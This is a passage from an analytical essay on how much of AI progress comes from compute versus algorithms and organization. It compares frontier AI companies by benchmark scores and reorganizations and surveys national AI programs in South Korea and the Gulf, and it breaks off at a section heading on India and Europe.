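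Kaplan also points to gains that come after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Like the similar gains of OpenAI's models, these don't show how much came from algorithms and how much from compute, because a lab can also spend more compute on reinforcement learning.

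#### Which models count

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Mertens and colleagues leave out ten reasoning models because they have no data on the compute these models use to work through a problem at length before answering. Without them, GPT-4.5 is the best model of the last period, but OpenAI's o1, which came out earlier, scored higher on both Anthropic's index and Ho and colleagues' index. When Mertens and colleagues include the reasoning models, frontier progress depends less on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

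The regression also shows no shared progress between the second period and the third. The period effect is 0.70 for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for mid-2024 to early 2025. Reasoning models appeared in the third period, but the study excludes them, which may be why it shows no progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

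Progress may have sped up again after the data end. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation group METR, examines OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting a fixed set of code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. More compute also lowers this error, so the figures alone can't show that algorithms caused the change. Radar Digital notes that progress on measures of capability did not speed up by a similar amount.

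#### What counts as algorithmic progress

The two sides also define algorithmic progress differently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts every reduction in compute, whatever its source, whereas Mertens and colleagues divide efficiency into a part shared across developers, a part specific to each developer and a part specific to each model.

For the top models, the three parts are +0.7, +0.3 and −1.3. They add up to −0.3, which would make GPT-4.5 slightly less efficient than Llama 2 70B, so adding them doesn't settle the conflict. But GPT-4.5 was unusually large and its compute estimate is uncertain, and a comparison that ended with a reasoning model could look very different. The choice of models therefore explains more of the conflict than the definition does.

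Ho and colleagues use the broad definition and include reasoning models. They combine 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To find out what compute is worth on this scale, they compare larger and smaller models from the same family, which share the same data and methods. They then fit

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the value of compute and b the quality of the algorithms. They find an average k of 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The frontier as a whole gained about 0.55 units a year, so algorithms account for slightly more than half of the gain and compute for most of the rest.

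This is probably the fairest single estimate for the period, but it is very imprecise. Only three model families, all versions of Llama, had enough data to estimate k, and the estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. At fixed compute, algorithms would have added between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the frontier's progress. The low end would support Mertens and colleagues, and the high end would support Kaplan.

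In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested where efficiency gains come from by training small models on every combination of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. A new developer could have downloaded all of these improvements, so they don't reflect anyone's private skill.

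| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and methods, small models, pretraining only | About 1.9-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, no reasoning models | About 3.4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | All sources of efficiency, among the best models | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | All sources of efficiency, among the models that reach a given level most cheaply | 16- to 60-fold |

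The estimates rise as the definition gets broader, which suggests that some of the difference between them comes from the definitions used. The MIRI figure is mainly relevant to developers that are catching up.

#### When compute and algorithms can't be separated

Some of the disagreement over how much computing power and developer skill each contribute cannot be resolved, because certain methods, such as the transformer, work better with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that if the trend in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments continues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would reach about 91-fold at the scale of the first transformers in 2017.

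*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a new method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in a run of 10²⁵. Two people can then disagree about the method without either making a mistake. Someone who measures it in the small run will give compute almost all the credit for later progress, while someone who measures it in the large run will call it a major breakthrough.

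The main regression assumes that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of compute vary over time. Ten times as much compute added 0.64 to the log-odds in the first period, and 0.13 and 0.16 more than that in the two later periods. Such increases would be expected if newer methods worked better at scale, but both are smaller than their standard errors.

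Finding better methods also takes a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 mentions experiments and synthetic data among its uses. The total for one training run leaves out most of this compute, so a lab can train its best model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still depend on an enormous cluster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

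software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI systems. Under the exponents used here, which are assumed rather than measured, a lab with four times as much research compute as a rival and the same labor makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. The rival would need about three times as much effective labor to keep up. Good organization could supply some of that by helping researchers choose better experiments and learn from each other's results. But if the richer lab is equally well organized, it will keep its lead, and the regression's estimate of its developer effect may then include an advantage it bought.

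## Comparisons between AI companies

Comparing well-chosen pairs of companies can help separate the effects of management from those of money. If two companies have similar resources but very different results, something other than resources must explain the gap. A company that has far fewer resources than another but matches its results must be making up for the shortage somehow, perhaps through better organization.

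Comparing AI companies requires a common measure of results. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for, make up 60% of its fifth version, released in October 2026.

Anthropic and Meta had similar resources. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 20% more compute than Meta's AI lab. The regression estimates that this difference would raise a score of 50% by less than two percentage points. Yet Anthropic's best model scored 65 points in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

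OpenAI used almost three times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025. But in August 2026 their best models were tied at 61 points on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The compute estimates are much older than the models, and some labs have since grown faster than others. The companies also differ in age, products and owners, so management is only one of many possible explanations. Comparing one company before and after a change removes some of these differences.

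The table shows Epoch AI's compute estimates where they exist, and capital spending for companies that build their own data centers. The spending figures are rounded from company accounts and include spending unrelated to frontier AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

| Company | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) or 2025 capital spending | Serious entry | Main reorganizations | Best score on version 5 of the index |
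|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 2015 | Board fired and reinstated its chief executive, November 2023; new corporate structure, October 2025 | 62 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 2021, by former OpenAI staff | None comparable | 65 |
| Google | 1.6 million; $91 billion | 2011, Google Brain | Merger of Brain and DeepMind, April 2023 | Slightly above 60 |
| Meta | 1.0 million; $72 billion | 2013, AI research lab | Superintelligence Labs, June 2025; 7,000 staff moved to AI teams, May 2026 | 44 for Muse Wonder; at most 50 for Muse Wonder Full |
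| xAI | 0.6 million | 2023 | Merger with X, March 2025; merger with SpaceX, February 2026 | At most 50 in October |
| Microsoft | About $120 billion | 2024, Microsoft AI | Superintelligence team, November 2025 | Not on the main chart |
| Amazon | About $130 billion | 2023 | Models and chips under one executive, December 2025 | Not on the main chart |
| Apple | About $13 billion | 2024 | New leaders for Siri and for AI, 2025 | Not on the main chart |

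Meta and xAI scored at most 50 points in the October ranking, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came sixth with 50. The main chart covers 27 selected models from 16 developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are not among those developers, although all three are far richer than most of them.

### Meta

Meta started early in AI, hiring the pioneer Yann LeCun in 2013 and creating PyTorch, a software library widely used by researchers to build models. Its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were popular partly because anyone could download them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, did much worse. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Complicated AI Context*, calls it "an unmitigated disaster" and thinks rivals got ahead of Meta by using mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text.

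If Siegler is right, Meta's problem was absorptive capacity. Meta had plenty of chips and good researchers but was slow to adopt a method that other developers had already published. Siegler is a commentator without inside knowledge of the project, though, and the late choice of design may not be the whole explanation.

Meta also had trouble with evaluation. It entered a different version of Llama 4 in Arena's ranking from the one it released, and was accused of gaming the leaderboard. LeCun, who did not run the Llama project, later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions for different benchmarks. This resembles Braut-Hegghammer's account of scientists who hide bad news, but in her cases the truth took years to come out, while Llama 4's users noticed its weaknesses within days.

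Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began asking outsiders for advice that month. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts Zuckerberg's call with Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labeling company Scale AI. Two days later Wang sent a long memo, arguing that Meta needed a small number of excellent people and should be willing to start from scratch. Meta then invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI, hired Wang to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, and used enormous pay packages to recruit researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals.

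LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, now reported to the 28-year-old Wang. LeCun left at the end of 2025, as did other senior people. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) quotes LeCun's complaint that Wang has "no experience with research". On Hymans's account, putting a manager without research experience above experienced scientists should have damaged the work.

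The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 after nine months of work. According to LabIndex's *Muse Spark*, an entry on an unsigned website, the model scored 52 on the index at the time. That put it fourth, five points behind the leaders from OpenAI and Google and one behind Anthropic's best model. It also matched the larger Llama 4 model with a tenth of the compute.

Much of a tenfold gain in one year may reflect progress across the industry rather than the new team being better than the old one. If efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an average frontier developer would have achieved most of that gain. The new team's own contribution would then be less than twofold, but the sixfold estimate is so uncertain that the contribution could also be zero or considerably more. Still, keeping up with the average is an achievement for a lab that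 had just fallen behind.

#### How near the frontier Meta is

By early September, Meta seemed to have almost caught up. Muse Spark 1.3, its fourth model in five months, scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). The leader, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 66 (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index*, 2026). However, only selected partners could use Meta's new model.

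Then Artificial Analysis changed the tests. According to its *Muse Spark 1.3*, the same model scores only 37 on the new version, about the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October as its first "frontier-class" model, scores seven points higher but was 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

The new tests are harder and spread the scores out. The best Chinese open-weight model's distance from the leader also grew, from 3 points to 12. But the wider spread can't fully explain Meta's drop, because it would not by itself change the order of the models. Meta may have tuned its models to the older, more public tests, or the new index may give more weight to scientific work that Meta had neglected. Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of the October model, had the best score of any model on the knowledge work test, one of the nine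 in the index.

A lower price doesn't explain the gap either, since Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. Meta does better with small models. Its Muse Ember scores 36 for $0.14 per task, and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs almost three times as much for the same score. Meta therefore develops strong cheap models, but its best model is probably still well behind.

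#### The reorganization that went badly

In May 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to AI teams, a much larger change than the founding of its new lab. In July, Zuckerberg conceded to employees, in a recording that Reuters obtained, that the reorganization was not as "clean" as it should have been and that executives had misjudged the timing. He also said that progress on AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations*.

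In January and February, when Meta's executives were very optimistic about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, they planned to reorganize thousands of people around what they thought AI would soon be able to do. They carried out the reorganization, but AI couldn't yet do what they had expected. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, reports that in August the company, for the same reason, dropped a plan to lay off thousands more. Canceling a plan whose assumptions have failed is a sign of organizational capacity, and Saddam's scientists took years to do anything similar.

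Morale suffered at Meta. The company had started recording employees' clicks and keystrokes to train its agents, and more than 1,600 people signed a petition against the recording. Meta suspended the program in June after private conversations became visible to all staff. Some of the people moved to AI teams complained of "mind-numbing" work.

Hymans would expect unhappy, closely watched staff to produce worse technology, but Meta's Superintelligence Labs released better models in July, September and October. This is only a weak test of the theory, because the employees who complained probably do not train Meta's best models. The releases do suggest that a company can protect a small, well-paid lab while managing everyone else badly, much as General Nie protected China's weapons scientists.

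### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, later than any other company that now competes near the frontier. It built data centers unusually quickly, including Colossus 2, the largest in operation in September 2026. Yet on November 10, according to International Business Times UK, Musk said xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

A lab with the biggest single data center does not necessarily have the most compute, because its rivals may have more chips in total, spread over many sites. At the end of 2025, xAI had the least compute of the five leading developers. It also rents chips to its competitors. This may be because it has more than it can use well, in which case compute is not what limits it, or because its owner, SpaceX, wants the money for other things.

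For most of 2026, xAI improved quickly. On the version of the index in use in August, Grok 4.3 had 38 points, Grok 4.5 had 56, and Grok 4.6 had 61, only two behind Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 came five weeks after Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), published under the company's new name, attributes the latest gain to a longer supplementary training run, better data and an improved optimizer. Engineers then had Grok 4.5 write new training examples for its successor and used other models to filter out the bad ones. The gain came mostly from methods and organization, although it also took more compute.

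The rapid improvement came after heavy turnover, including the departure of half of xAI's twelve founders by February 2026. Departures of senior scientists were the clearest public sign of trouble in Yugoslavia's nuclear program, but they were a poor guide to xAI's performance over the next six months. An AI company can replace people much faster than Yugoslavia could, and some of the founders may have left because Musk wanted to replace them.

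EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages, with its own C and C++ systems for reinforcement learning and for running models. Musk named the rewrite as one reason for Grok 4.8's delay. Such a rewrite takes months at first but may save time on every later model, so the delay alone doesn't show that the decision was bad. Under Hymans's theory, it would matter a great deal whether the engineers asked for the rewrite or Musk imposed it.

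In August xAI was two points from the top, but in October it was at least eight points behind on the new tests. An analyst who compared xAI with OpenAI in August would have concluded that xAI used its compute far more efficiently. By October, xAI's efficiency would have looked much more ordinary in the same comparison.

### Google

Google had the best starting position of any company. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, it designed its own AI chips, and it owned two of the world's best AI labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. The two labs developed separate language models and competed for people and computing power. OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. The launch advertisement for Google's first response, the chatbot Bard, showed it making a factual mistake.

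In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that a single team backed by all of Google's computing resources would make faster progress. The new lab released its first Gemini model eight months later. In 2024, Google also moved other model-building teams and the Gemini app's staff into the lab. By spring 2025, about two years after the merger, Gemini 2.5 Pro topped Arena's ranking.

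Of the three companies, Google offers the best evidence that organization matters. It had the same owner, the same kind of chips and many of the same researchers before and after the merger. The merger mainly changed who decided what to build and which projects got the compute. It combined two strong teams that had each had only part of what they needed for one very large model.

However, ChatGPT had also frightened Google's executives, who would probably have given language models far more money and attention even without a merger. Nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from this change in priorities. Google also reportedly spent $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors.

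Competing teams do not always hold an organization back. Pakistan, for example, built a nuclear bomb with two rival organizations. Duplication is probably more harmful when one project needs most of the available resources, as a frontier training run does, than when there are enough resources for both teams to finish.

Google's results in 2026 also show how quickly a ranking can change without a comparable change in organization. In April its best model shared first place on the index. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed six developers with more than 50 points, and Google was not among them. It was at least ten points behind the leader and below Meta and two Chinese companies. In October it was eight points behind, and by mid-November about five, after two releases in quick succession.

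Google's management is very unlikely to have gone from excellent in April to poor in July and back to good in November, so most of the swings in its gap must come from the timing of releases and changes to the tests. A ten-point gap on one date is therefore weak evidence about how well a company is run. Meta's Muse Wonder has a 21-point gap, larger than any of Google's known gaps in these months, so Meta probably has a real disadvantage.

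### Explanations other than management

Starting late explains little about where the five leading developers stand today. Google and Meta began serious AI research years before OpenAI existed, and Anthropic, which leads the index, is ten years younger than Google Brain. xAI came within two points of the top in about three years. A late start matters less to a company that can hire people who have already done the work elsewhere than to one that has to learn everything itself.

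Companies also use compute for purposes other than building better models. OpenAI's advantage over xAI in training compute was probably smaller than its advantage in total compute, because so much of its compute went to serving users. This explanation works less well for Meta, because Epoch AI's figure covers Meta's AI lab and excludes the chips used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The lab had few outside customers before the Muse app launched in September 2026.

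#### Companies that chose not to compete

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple could all afford a frontier lab, but their absence from the top of the index does not show that they are badly organized. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models for years. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, Microsoft built many of its earlier models, including the Phi models that did well in the regression, by drawing on other developers' models. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself.

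Microsoft is now trying to build frontier models of its own. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, contains the claim that "Intelligence is now a function of compute". If compute alone were enough, Microsoft should already have one of the best models. In Microsoft's own tests, its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 97.0% on a mathematics competition, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 95.6% and behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.8%. Neither Claude model was Anthropic's latest by the end of the year. Microsoft has been trying for about a year and may simply need more time.

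Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it profits from frontier AI without having the best model of its own. Apple's case is less clear. It promised a much more capable Siri in 2024, postponed it in March 2025, and agreed in January 2026 to base its models on Google's Gemini. Using Gemini was a strategic choice, but Apple made it after its own attempt had run into trouble. To tell whether a company chose not to build a frontier model or tried and failed, an analyst has to look at what the company intended before it knew the result.

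#### Luck

Anthropic led the index every month from June to November 2026, with five different models. Luck is a weaker explanation for this record than for a single month's lead, which could come from one lucky training run or from releasing a model the week before the index came out. The six months are not independent evidence, because each model builds on methods and data from the one before, and a single good idea in early 2026 could have kept the company ahead for the rest of the year. But a lab still has to recognize such an idea, use it in model after model, and stop rivals from overtaking it.

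### What is known about how the labs are run

Outsiders know much more about who runs these companies than about how they make decisions. Journalists report hirings, departures and reorganizations, but they rarely learn how a lab divides its compute between teams, who can stop a training run, or how often internal tests correctly predict a model's performance.

Control at the top is easier to observe. Zuckerberg has near-absolute power over Meta, according to The Straits Times, and Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Meta and xAI also had the lowest scores of the five leading developers in late 2026. If scores were unrelated to control, there would be a one in ten chance of the two founder-controlled companies taking the bottom two places, since there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five.

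This fits the theories about personal rule but is very weak evidence for them, because it is easy to find a pattern in five companies after seeing the results. The pattern also depends on the date. In August and early September, xAI and Meta were both within a few points of the top, while Google was probably further behind.

Personal control can even help. Zuckerberg recalls discussing whether to spend "$100 billion or $200 billion" on Wang's plan. A chief executive who had to persuade a skeptical board might have spent less or waited longer. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang that a bad model would badly hurt the company's finances. Her warnings show that someone near the top could speak openly about failure, which nobody around Saddam would have dared to do.

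Turmoil among executives did not keep OpenAI from the frontier. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after almost all employees threatened to leave. Several senior researchers left over the following year. OpenAI still had the second-best model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Perhaps it would have been further ahead without the turmoil. Or a lab's capacity may depend mainly on the routines of the teams that train its models, which can survive a crisis among executives.

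### Whether money can buy organizational capacity

Meta hired individual specialists, but it is harder to tell whether it also gained the ability to make them work together. Its new lab took nine months to produce a competitive model and about fourteen months to reach third place on the old index. That is fast compared with the 17 years that the later nuclear programs took, and it counts against the idea that a developer that falls behind must stay behind. But Meta dropped on the new index, so its recovery is less complete than it seemed in September.

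Meta's recovery was also extremely expensive. Besides the investment in Scale AI and the salaries, Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and Witman reports that it plans to spend $130–145 billion in 2026, for a two-year total of more than $200 billion. Much of this pays for advertising systems and for data centers that future models will use, so the recovery cost less than the total, but nobody outside Meta can say how much less. Meta was still recruiting in August, when it hired Luke Metz, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years.

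Before Meta began buying talent, it had clusters that its engineers knew how to run, its own training software, enormous amounts of data, and people who had built four generations of models. By Cohen and Levinthal's account, this gave it the background to absorb what the new recruits knew. Meta's case therefore shows that money can repair a lab with good foundations, but it provides much less evidence about an organization that has only money.

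The history of xAI is better evidence on that point, because the company did not exist before 2023. Its founders brought know-how from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and other labs. Anthropic began similarly, when a group of colleagues left OpenAI together. Both cases fit the tacit-knowledge account. But Anthropic's founders chose to leave, and an outsider with a large budget could not simply have hired the same team.

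Microsoft's experience shows that buying talent can also produce little for years. IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI models explained* dates the creation of Microsoft AI to March 2024, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the start-up Inflection, joined the company with most of Inflection's staff. If the tacit-knowledge account is right, hiring people who had already built models together should have worked better than Meta's recruiting from many different labs. Two years later, Microsoft had a respectable model but not a leading one. This does not refute the account, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI and its modest ambitions during most of that time may explain the result.

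Meta's two reorganizations suggest that the number of people involved also affects whether a reorganization succeeds. Under the same chief executive and with the same funding, a small group of expensive researchers made rapid progress, while an effort to move thousands of existing employees into AI work disappointed the person who ordered it. The tasks were different, and the larger change may need more time. But a company can negotiate with fifty researchers one by one, whereas changing how all its employees work requires the kind of organizational capacity Meta was trying to acquire.

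Finally, companies cannot all hire their way to this capacity at once, because few people have trained a frontier model and a lab that hires them takes them from a rival. Meta could outbid others because its advertising business earned more than $26 billion in profit in the first three months of 2026. It could also offer researchers enormous computing clusters, colleagues they respected and jobs in California. An employer without those advantages would have to pay more for the same people, and some of them would refuse at any price.

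## National AI programs in the Gulf, India, South Korea and Europe

Governments that fund their own AI models compete with Meta and its rivals for the same few researchers, usually with less to offer. Their programs are the closest AI parallel to state nuclear programs, because a government can fund them for years before seeing results. But AI programs have several goals, where a nuclear program has one obvious one. A country that wants a model that works well in its own language can succeed even if the model is worse than Claude at physics.

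South Korea's national AI model project began in June 2025 with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

The United Arab Emirates is developing both general-purpose models and models for local use. MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, builds the general-purpose K2 models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center, makes the Falcon models, and one of its newest is for the Emirati dialect (Alsuwaidi 2026, *Falcon-Emirati*).

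The other programs are mainly meant to support local languages, secure national control or build a data center business. In India, a co-founder of the start-up Sarvam warns that foreign models could make the country a "digital colony," according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He or she wants models that work by voice in Indian languages, the article reports. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has an Arabic model, Allam, but mostly builds data centers. The French company Mistral sells models that customers can run on their own servers, and the European Union plans large computing centers called gigafactories.

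| Program | Who decides and who builds | Money | Chips | Best model on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Abu Dhabi's government; MBZUAI and TII | No published total for the models | Up to 4,096 rented for one Falcon model in 2023 | K2 Horizon: 47 in September, 19 behind the leader |
| Saudi Arabia | The state investment fund and the oil company Aramco; Humain | $2.6 billion from Aramco for 49% of Humain | About 27,000 more planned from late 2026 | Allam: below 47 or unrated in August |
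| India | The IT ministry; Sarvam and other selected developers | About $1.25 billion over five years | 4,096 promised to Sarvam for six months | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model: below 47 or unrated in August |
| South Korea | The science ministry; competing companies | 4.6 trillion won ($3.4 billion) budgeted for 2027 | About 1,000 per team; 10,000 planned | Motif 3: 47 in August, about 16 behind |
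| France and the EU | Mistral's owners; the European Commission and member states | €1.7 billion raised by Mistral in 2025; at least €20 billion planned for gigafactories | 3,000 used for one Mistral model in 2025 | Mistral's models: below 47 or unrated in August |

In August, the Korean science ministry described Motif 3, which scored 47, as tenth in the world and the best model from outside the United States and China. The table therefore puts the Indian, Saudi and French models below 47. K2 Horizon matched Motif 3's score on September 3, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 66, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

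These scores may overstate the abilities of both models. Artificial Analysis changed its tests the next day and again in October, and the scores of models from smaller developers could have fallen as far as that of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did.

### South Korea's elimination contest

The Korean science ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages. It dropped two in January 2026, including one led by the internet company Naver. It then changed the rules to let in another team, led by the start-up Motif Technologies. In August it eliminated that team, although the team's model, Motif 3, had the best benchmark score of the four remaining models.

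The scoring system made this possible. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user tests. The Intelligence Index counted for 25 of the benchmark points, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif scored 47 on the index, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31. Motif's lead over LG therefore became

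(47 − 31) × 25 / 100 = 4 points

The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user tests and 2.4 points apart in the expert assessments. A team with by far the most capable model could still come last.

The ministry chose these weights because it wanted models that Korean companies would use, and because it had agreed the criteria with the competitors. But its official goal was to get within 5% of the world's best models, which would have meant a raw index score of about 60 in August. Motif had reached 75% of the leader's score, while LG, which advanced, had reached 49%.

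Braut-Hegghammer and Kampani both stress that scientists' work needs independent checks. South Korea had such checks, but they measured something different from the stated goal. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon later questioned whether an evaluation system from a year and a half earlier still made sense.

A shortage of chips alone could explain the gap. The ministry gave each team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026. Even if each chip does the work of three H100s, a team's allocation provides one two-hundredth of the computing power xAI used at the end of 2025. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, 200 times as much training compute raises a score from 50% to 86%. The comparison is rough because the Korean companies also have their own chips and no lab puts all its chips into one training run.

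#### A new mandate after sixteen months

In October 2026 the South Korean government announced a separate frontier project. Nam (2026) describes in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* a plan to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and 0.8 trillion on training data, with private investors adding their own money. Second vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said the competing companies themselves had asked for resources to be pooled. Parliament passed the budget on December 2, with 4.6 trillion won for the model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*).

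Ryu also lowered the goal. On October 2, he told reporters that competing on equal terms with rich American companies was unrealistic, and aimed instead for a model close to China's best open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). This is still ambitious, because the best Chinese open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader under the tests used until late October.

The first contest will continue, but with more emphasis on models for particular industries. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was also originally meant to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Choi wants the government to define the new project's goals and timeline.

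Strong institutions also slowed the new project. Bae first considered giving it to the contest's two winners, but each would have received over 10,000 chips instead of about 1,000. He expected accusations of favoritism, so he switched to an open call and a government equity stake. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026) reports that an opposition lawmaker also demanded the budget draft the ministry had submitted on May 29. Bae conceded that officials had kept minutes of only some planning meetings.

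The project should start in March 2027, nine months after that draft. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the leading developers will become almost four times as efficient in those nine months. Hymans expects rule-bound states to be better at large technical projects, but rules that stop a minister from favoring one company take time to follow. The rules may still be worth the delay if they also stop the minister from choosing a bad company.

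### The Gulf

The Gulf states seem to test how far money can take an AI program without a deep research base. MBZUAI's latest results are impressive. Its K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token, and scored 30 points higher than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Libya's nuclear program also had money and foreign equipment, but it never produced a comparable result.

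The tacit-knowledge account predicts that a team will improve with practice, as this one did in going from 17 points to 47, but better published methods could also have produced much of the gain. Abu Dhabi also brought in expertise as well as buying chips. MBZUAI hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University and opened labs in Silicon Valley and Paris, where it can recruit people who don't want to move to the Gulf. The UAE is therefore a better test of whether a rich state can import a research base than of whether it can do without one.

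TII's history is less encouraging. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, and ranked it just behind OpenAI's GPT-4. Three years later, TII was releasing small Arabic models. It may have decided that dialects were a better use of its money, or it may have narrowed its goal after falling behind. Apple's use of Google's Gemini could likewise reflect either a spending choice or a failure to keep up.

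Saudi Arabia hasn't really tested how far money can take it at the AI frontier. The price reported in Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) values Humain, the Saudi AI company, at about $5.3 billion. Anthropic spent almost twice that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Most of Humain's next chips won't train Saudi models. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 planned megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the total at about 27,000 chips, so roughly 11,000 would remain for other uses. The foreign cloud company Nebius will be the first customer at another Humain site. Humain could succeed by renting out computing capacity without building a competitive model,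 so forecasters who count all Saudi chips as Saudi training compute will overestimate its ability to develop one.

### India and Europe

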